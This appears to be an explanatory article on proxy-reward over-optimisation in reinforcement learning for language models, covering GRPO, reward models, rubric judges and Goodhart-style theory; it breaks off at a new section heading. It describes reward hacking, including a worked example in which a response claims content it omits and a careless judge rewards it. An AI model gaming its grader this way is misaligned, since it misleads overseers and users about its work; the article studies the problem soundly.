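# Over-optimisation of proxy rewards and sudden reward spikes in long reinforcement-learning runs for language models

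## How a language model is trained on a stand-in reward

Over-optimisation of a proxy reward is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model's score on a stand-in for quality keeps rising while the quality itself falls. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the act, and becomes more likely to repeat acts that earned high rewards. Developers use this method late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it and, in most recipes, has learned from examples to follow instructions.

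The reward is easy to define for some tasks, such as arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. But for most of what people ask of a language model, such as explaining a test result or summarising a contract, nobody can write down a formula for how good an answer is. Developers therefore build an approximation of the quality they want, called the *proxy reward*, and train the model on that. The quality itself is called the *true reward*.

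### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. The policy's probability of writing a response is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in it.

1. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several responses to each. Each response is a *rollout*.
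2. The proxy reward gives every rollout a number.
3. The algorithm computes each rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than expected.
4. The optimiser changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

The next step samples new rollouts from the updated policy, so the policy produces its own training data. A behaviour that scored well appears more often in the next batch, where it can score well again.

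*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. At that scale, a flaw in the reward that only one rollout in 100,000 would hit by chance could still produce undeserved reward about fifty times.

### Kinds of proxy reward

A *reward model* is a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score. Human preferences supply the training data. For the InstructGPT models, OpenAI's researchers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired about 40 contractors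 and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. They then split each ranking into pairs. The reward model learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a simple and widely used description of such comparisons:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_a$. That probability is 73% if $y_a$ scores 1 point higher than $y_b$, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts $r$ to maximise the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a single score such as 3.2 can't be interpreted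 on its own.

The InstructGPT reward model had two weaknesses from the start. The contractors who compared responses to train it agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most of the responses they compared came from the language model before reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on little text like what a policy writes late in a long run.

A *judge* is a language model that grades responses, usually on the strength of a prompt alone. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the plainest version as a baseline: the judge reads the prompt and the response and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Their own proposal breaks the mark up. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted fraction met:

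$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. In their experiments a language model wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria each. Essential criteria weighed 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls weighed 0.9 and had positive wording, so that a response earned the weight by avoiding the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that allows negative weights: a response earns the absolute value of the weight when the judge does not find the fault, and the denominator sums absolute values.

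A rubric is easier to inspect than a single opaque score, but it is written in prose, so the reward depends on how the judge interprets each line. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that a rubric's ambiguities and level of detail affect training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, concludes that rubric judges err mostly by accepting work that does not meet the criteria. Such errors are more dangerous than withholding a deserved reward, because they reward the policy for something it did not do, and training then reinforces that behaviour.

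A program can check some answers without a learned grader, such as the number at the end of a mathematics problem or code that has to pass a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single criterion, $c_1$, which is a match against the known answer. DeepSeek-AI used such rules for mathematics, coding and logic in *DeepSeek-R1*, and avoided neural reward models for those tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. These checks are reliable but narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that scoring only the final answer gives the same mark to a proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

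### From rewards to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind R1 and behind the rubric experiments above. It takes "better than expected" to mean better than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

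Suppose a user asks why their ears hurt when a plane lands and what they can do about it. The rubric has five criteria with weights that add up to 10, and the policy writes four rollouts.

| Criterion (weight) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the pressure difference across the eardrum (3) | met | met | met | met |
| Suggests swallowing, yawning or chewing (3) | met | met | – | – |
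| Explains when to see a doctor (2) | met | – | met | – |
| Mentions that a cold makes it worse (1) | – | met | – | – |
| Stays under 150 words (1) | met | – | – | – |
| **Reward** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Advantage** | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The four rollouts have a mean reward of 0.6 and a population standard deviation of 0.224. The update makes A much more probable, B slightly more probable, and C and D less probable.

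Suppose D now opens with a sentence saying that it will cover the cause, the remedies and when to see a doctor, but still covers only the cause. A careless judge credits the second and third criteria, which raises D's reward from 0.3 to 0.8. The advantages for A, B, C and D become +1.18, −0.17, −1.52 and +0.51. Training now makes D more likely and B less likely, although B is unchanged and is still the better answer.

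Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. If 15 of 16 rollouts tie and one scores higher, that one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, whether the gap is half a point or a hundredth. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a rare trick that barely raises the reward. If all the rollouts tie, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on the subject, lists such groups among the silent bugs in training code. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the denominator.

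The full GRPO objective, which the optimiser maximises, adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{mean}_i\ \mathrm{mean}_t\ \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mathrm{mean}_t$ averages over the tokens of one rollout, and $\mathrm{mean}_i$ then averages over the $G$ rollouts in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability that token had when the policy sampled it. The two probabilities differ because developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, so the policy had already changed 15 times by the last portion.

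*Clipping* removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.10, there is no further incentive to raise it above 0.12 in a good rollout or lower it below 0.08 in a bad one. Values of 0.1 to 0.2 are common, though DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in one stage of R1's training, which barely limits the ratio. It found that a low value cut off the learning signal for many tokens and that a high one could make training unstable. Clipping slows the model's change but doesn't limit the total change over a run, because the ratio is reset with each new batch of rollouts.

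Distance is the business of the last term. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the starting point of the run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

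The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a policy always gives one response that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat reduces the objective. The InstructGPT team subtracted a similar penalty from the reward at each token to limit over-optimisation.

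Many GRPO implementations drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). DeepSeek-AI kept it, with $\beta$ at 0.001, but replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement.

### What goes wrong

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply it to learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Training against the proxy improves the real objective up to a point, then harms it. Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to a change in the policy's responses. Early in a run, the responses resemble those the grader was built on, and high scores go with real quality. Later, the policy produces kinds of response that were rare or absent in that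 material, and superficial marks of quality can dominate the score. OpenAI's researchers had already reported the effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher reward-model scores went with summaries that people liked less.

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. An *exploit* is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true one, like D's opening sentence. Much of the literature calls the use of exploits reward hacking. A *reward spike* is an abrupt rise in proxy reward within a small part of a run. *Collapse* is a lasting loss of capability, or a degeneration of the text, during training, regardless of the reward curve.

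A sudden jump can have a harmless cause, so it does not prove that the model has found an exploit. R1-Zero's performance rose sharply at step 8,200 because DeepSeek-AI had just doubled the maximum response length, which let the model finish longer chains of reasoning.

Two different failures can ruin a long run. The first is an exploited reward, in which the training software works as designed but the grader is flawed. The score rises while the answers get worse, and the optimiser's own statistics may look healthy throughout. The second is a numerical breakdown, in which the updates go wrong even though the reward may be sound. One cause is training-inference mismatch, where the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities for the same tokens. During a breakdown, the score often falls, and the gradients, which set the direction and size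 of each update, may grow. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, may fall or rise sharply.

Replacing the proxy with the true reward would distinguish an exploit from a numerical breakdown, because the exploit would immediately stop being rewarded while the breakdown would continue. The usual charts are less reliable for this. Lambert's rough danger signs for a run are spikes in the mean reward, a KL divergence above 10, clipping on more than half of all tokens, responses that keep getting longer, and entropy that drops to zero. Several of these fit either failure. For example, a policy also loses entropy when it has found one phrase that its judge always scores highly.

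### What takes the place of the true reward

That swap is almost never possible, because nobody can compute the true reward. Human raters come closest to it, but Gao and colleagues judged them too expensive for the many measurements of small differences that their curves required. They instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, used it to label the comparisons, and trained smaller proxies on its labels. A *gold reward* is a stronger scorer that experimenters use in this role and keep out of training. It lets them measure over-optimisation exactly, but only relative to another model's scores.

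Mahmoud and colleagues re-marked the responses of rubric-trained policies with a panel of three stronger judges from different developers. They call the panel a stronger reference but "not ground truth". The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with one another. By contrast, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that injects known biases into a judge, so researchers know in advance which behaviour is the exploit and can identify its *onset*, the step at which it starts to spread. How far these artificial flaws behave like natural ones is an open question.

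The true reward is easiest to handle in theoretical work, where researchers can write it as a symbol and assume what they need about it. Developers describing their own failed runs have the most difficulty, because they must rely on benchmark scores and on what they noticed in the outputs, often afterwards. Mathematics with checkable answers is the natural setting for studying numerical breakdowns, because the proxy is so close to the true reward that a collapse cannot be blamed on the grader.

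## Theory: what happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

In a proof, we can treat the true reward as a function like any other. Let $v(y)$ be the true reward of a response $y$ and $r(y)$ its proxy reward, and call $r(y) - v(y)$ the error. Most of the results below concern a single prompt, so the notation omits it. This section examines how the average of $v$ changes as a policy gets better at earning $r$.

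### The optimum under a KL penalty

Theorists usually drop GRPO's clipping and its average over tokens, and keep only the average reward and the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This simplified problem has an exact solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that relies only on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Start from a candidate answer:

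$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

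The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The remaining term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

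The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. A large $\beta$ keeps this factor near 1 and the policy near the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response.

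*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how abruptly that factor can come to dominate. A policy mostly writes good responses, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally writes bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good responses correctly but overrates the bad ones. Suppose it gives bad responses +1, and they make up one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses.

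| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Share of bad responses | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.1% | −0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | −0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | −0.96 | 6.4 |

The switch happens around $\beta = 0.145$, where the factor is about 1,000, enough to offset the rarity of the bad responses. Yet this judge scores 99.9% of the reference policy's responses correctly, so a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 90% chance of finding no scoring errors.

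### Independent noise

The mildest kind of error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Gao and colleagues work out this case under the name *regressional Goodhart*. Let the proxy be $r = v + z$, where the noise $z$ is independent of $v$ and both are normally distributed. The expected true reward of a response with proxy score $c$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid r = c] = \mathbb{E}[v] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[v] - \mathbb{E}[z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

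Suppose the true reward $v$ and the noise $z$ have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, each contributes equally to a given proxy score, so a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and half of the apparent gain is real. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter of the gain is real.

The KL-regularised optimum splits the gain in the same proportion. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{v/\beta}$ and $e^{z/\beta}$. For normal variables, each of these raises the mean of its variable by that variable's variance divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ with unit variances, the true reward and the noise each rise by 2 on average, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. With a perfect reward, the same KL divergence would give a true gain of $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8.

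Noise like this therefore makes optimisation less efficient and the proxy score misleading, but it never makes the true reward fall, because every extra point of proxy reward still brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues saw their gold reward fall, so they concluded that their proxies had another kind of error. They mainly suspected errors on responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

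### Harmful and harmless errors

The size of a proxy's error is a poor guide to the damage it does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. A judge that gives every response 5 points too many has a mean squared error of 25, but it ranks all responses correctly. The constant cancels in the formula for $\pi^*$ because it appears in both the numerator and $Z$. GRPO also removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. In contrast, the judge that overrated one response in a thousand had a mean squared error of only 0.004, but optimising against it did severe damage.

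The harm depends on how true reward changes along the proxy's own ranking. *Best-of-n sampling* is the easiest place to see this. A program draws $n$ responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Nothing is trained, but a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the resulting distribution is easy to calculate. If $u$ is a response's percentile in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, the chosen response's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. Writing $q(u)$ for the average true reward at percentile $u$, the expected true reward is

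$$V(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Suppose true reward rises linearly with a response's proxy percentile, $q(u) = u$, except in the top 1%, where it is zero because those responses are exploits. Then the expected true reward of best-of-$n$ is $V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$. Picking at random gives 0.49, best-of-10 gives 0.81, best-of-100 gives 0.36, and best-of-1,000 gives almost zero.

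*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) derives four possible shapes for the curve of true reward against $n$. The slope of $q$ at its two ends determines which shape occurs.

| Shape of the curve | True reward at the bottom of the proxy's ranking | True reward at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises | rises |
| Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") | rises | falls |
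| Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

The familiar rise and fall is therefore just one possible outcome. A proxy that is wrong about the responses it ranks highest will eventually cause problems, but one that only confuses mediocre responses with poor ones may be harmless.

Their theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward is too strong. For example, $q(u) = u - u^{30} + u^{1000}$ rises at both ends, so under the theorem it should give steady improvement. But its best-of-n curve, $\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+30} + \frac{n}{n+1000}$, climbs from 0.47 to 0.70 at $n = 6$, drops to 0.29 around $n = 170$, and then climbs towards 1. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a correct version, in which the best-of-n curve never turns more times than $q$ does. The four shapes are a complete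 list when $q$ turns at most once.

Gui and colleagues also show that a flaw affecting only the highest-ranked responses can stay hidden until $n$ is large. If two proxies differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking, their best-of-n results differ by at most $n\delta$ times the range of the true reward. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% can therefore change the best-of-100 result by at most 1% of that range, but it dominates the result once $n$ is well above 10,000. So a curve's rise up to the largest $n$ tested is no evidence that it will keep rising.

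### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal noise protects the true reward because extreme values are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so Dymetman's formula, which requires a finite $Z$, no longer applies.

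Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how bad this can get. For any heavy-tailed proxy with a finite mean, there are policies whose average proxy reward is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is as small as you like. They construct such a policy explicitly:

1. Take the distribution of proxy scores under the reference policy, and shift it so that its mean is 0. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability of a score above $t$.
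2. Choose a target gain $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$.
3. Multiply the probabilities of all responses that score above $t$ by the same factor, so that together they have probability $c/t$. Scale down all other responses evenly to make room.
4. The average score is now about $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses scores above $t$.
5. The KL divergence is approximately $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$, which is less than $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$.
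6. Raise $t$ and leave $c$ as it is. With a heavy tail, $\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero while the gain remains.

For a target gain of 10 points, a power law and an exponential tail give very different costs:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | KL divergence if $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ | KL divergence if $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
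| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, so its true reward can hardly have improved. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any light-tailed true reward, the average true reward approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. A language model could represent such a policy, because the proxy scores only the finished text, and suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts.

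In the exponential column, where the tail is light, making the top responses rarer and more extreme does not reduce the KL divergence needed to reach a given average proxy reward. A limit on KL divergence therefore also limits the average proxy reward. A theorem in the same work shows that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

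The Rényi divergence of order 2, a different measure of distance, would detect the power-law policy. It is the logarithm of the average factor by which the new policy multiplies probabilities. For the policy in the middle row, it is about 11.5 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.15. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite in cases where a KL limit does not.

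Gui and colleagues find the same dependence on tails in best-of-$n$ sampling, assuming a bounded true reward and independent errors. With normal errors, the true reward approaches its maximum as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it first improves and then falls back to the reference policy's average. An extreme score can come from a good response or a large error. When errors are normal, each additional point of error is less plausible than the last, so a very high score remains evidence of quality. When errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 1,001 is almost as plausible as one of 1,000, so a very high score no longer indicates quality.

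How soon the true reward declines depends on how heavy the error's tail is. In the simulations with Student-t errors, where fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail, the true reward fell within 512 samples in every setting with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still heavy by the definition, but the true reward was rising even at the largest $n$ tested, and the decline comes only beyond that.

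### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

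Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13 nats. This is a small gain for a large divergence, the opposite of the catastrophic case. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

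Gui and colleagues checked for a fall in true reward more directly, using public sets of responses with known correctness. They tested a range of learned reward models across five tasks and four base policies. True reward dropped among the highest-ranked responses in only a few cases, all in code generation. The sets had only 32 responses per prompt, so flaws that affect fewer than about 3% of responses would have been hard to detect.

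The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart does not apply to judges and rubrics. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed, and no policy can gain more than 1 point. The probability that the reference policy gives to responses near the maximum still varies. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and estimates this probability for each prompt. Optimising a bounded reward can still be harmful, as in the example of the overrated one in a thousand, where the judge gave only scores of 0 and 1.

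If real reward models are light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors do no harm, the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments should not have fallen as it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, so that the responses a reward model overrates most are also worse than average. They also say that better searches might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

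When the proxy's error depends on the true reward, optimisation can lower the true reward even without heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues prove this for normal errors whose spread varies with the true reward. As $n$ grows, best-of-n increasingly chooses responses from the quality level with the widest errors. If that level is a bad one, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. An unbiased proxy doesn't guarantee that more optimisation keeps helping either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every quality level, but only responses of middling quality have any error. As selection gets stricter, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, so the average true reward stalls at the upper edge of the middling range, although better responses exist.

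*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the error determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and the relationship between them then matters too. In one of its examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, so optimisation drives the goal to zero, and a lighter tail makes this happen faster. Testing a reward model's tails is therefore not enough without also checking the true quality of the responses it scores highest.

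### How much optimisation the data can support

So far the proxy has been given, with errors of some assumed shape. In practice its accuracy depends on how many comparisons people or stronger models have labelled. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling that combines the amount of data with the amount of optimisation:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

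- $\Delta$ is the gain, meaning the policy's average true reward minus the reference policy's.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible responses (not the logistic function that the Bradley–Terry formula denotes by the same letter).
- $K$ is the KL budget in nats, the furthest the policy may move from the reference policy on average.
- $M$ is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data.
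- $p$ is the probability that any given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. It stands in for how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others.

The formula is based on a deliberately simple model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and a prompt is a random selection of candidate responses. The reference policy chooses among the candidates regardless of their rewards.

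The part of the ceiling that involves $K$ follows from the identity used earlier for the KL-regularised optimum. If we replace the proxy with the true reward, measured from its mean, the identity implies $\Delta \le \beta K + \beta\log Z$ for every $\beta$. If the true reward is normally distributed, $\log Z = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The bound is then tightest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where it becomes $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and it holds even if the proxy is perfect.

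The part that involves $M$ comes from counting responses. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy that picks one of those gets only average quality in expectation. At most, the policy can choose the best of roughly $2pM$ candidates. The best of $m$ independent normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

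If $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$, then $2pM = 2{,}000$ and $\log 2{,}001 \approx 7.6$, so the gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{15.2}$, or about $3.9\sigma$. Moving the policy further than 7.6 nats does not raise this limit. With ten times the data, $\log 20{,}001 \approx 9.9$ and the limit is about $4.45\sigma$. A tenfold increase in labelling cost therefore adds 2.3 nats of useful movement and raises the limit by 14%. Doubling the original limit to $7.8\sigma$ would take about 8 billion times as much data.

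These figures are upper limits, and a real reward model may do much worse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some dataset and proxy can achieve a gain that grows in the same way, but with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. In the first example, the logarithm is then 1.5 instead of 7.6, so the guaranteed gain is far below the upper limit. The two bounds come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ only when the data and the budget are very large. Support for the square-root-of-a-logarithm form is partly empirical, since it also fits the peak gold rewards they measured with trained proxies.

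The theorem limits gains in true reward but does not predict a fall. In the construction that achieves the lower bound, the proxy for each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, so at worst true reward plateaus as $K$ rises. A fall requires a proxy that is overconfident about responses on which there is little data. Pessimistic rewards are meant to prevent this by lowering the score where the estimate is uncertain.

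### What these models leave out

Almost all of these results describe an outcome without modelling the training steps that might lead to it. They identify the best policy for a given $\beta$, the response that best-of-n returns, or a policy that exists somewhere in the space of all policies.

This matters most for the heavy-tail theorem. In the middle row of the power-law table, the reference policy produces a score above 1,000 once in a billion responses. At that rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have had about a 0.5% chance of including one. An algorithm that learns only from what it samples cannot reinforce a response it has never produced. It could reach such a response only through intermediate ones that are more common than the extreme response and better rewarded than average, and the theorem does not guarantee that any exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends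 on training dynamics, and that training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence than to settle into the catastrophic low-KL policy.

Wahi draws the same distinction between the policies a method can represent and those a particular optimiser finds. The two can differ even when the reward is correct. Suppose every valid answer earns 1 and every invalid one earns 0. As $\beta$ shrinks, the formula for $\pi^*$ removes the invalid answers and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions, so the policy remains diverse. But a real network may be unable to represent that exact distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the optimiser then drifts towards a policy the network can represent, which gives nearly all its probability to a single valid answer. This prediction is qualitative, but it implies that a run can lose most of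 its variety even when the grader has no flaws.

The formula is also of little use for predicting where a run with a very small $\beta$ will stop. At DeepSeek-AI's value of 0.001, one extra point of reward would multiply a response's odds by $e^{1000}$. The formula applies only loosely here, because GRPO rescales rewards and DeepSeek-AI kept replacing the reference policy, but no realistic run comes near such an optimum. How far the policy gets depends on the number and size of the updates. KL divergence is not a reliable measure of this progress either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward.

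These models can explain why a reward spike might be possible but not when it would occur, because they don't describe how a run changes over time. $\beta$ is usually fixed during a run, and each row of the first table describes a different finished run, so the jump in the share of bad responses from 13% to 96% as $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 is not a spike within one run. How quickly a rare exploit spreads within a run depends on how often the policy samples it and how strongly each update reinforces it. The models also assume that every update follows the mathematics exactly, so they cannot account for numerical breakdowns.

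## Experiments in which the true reward is known

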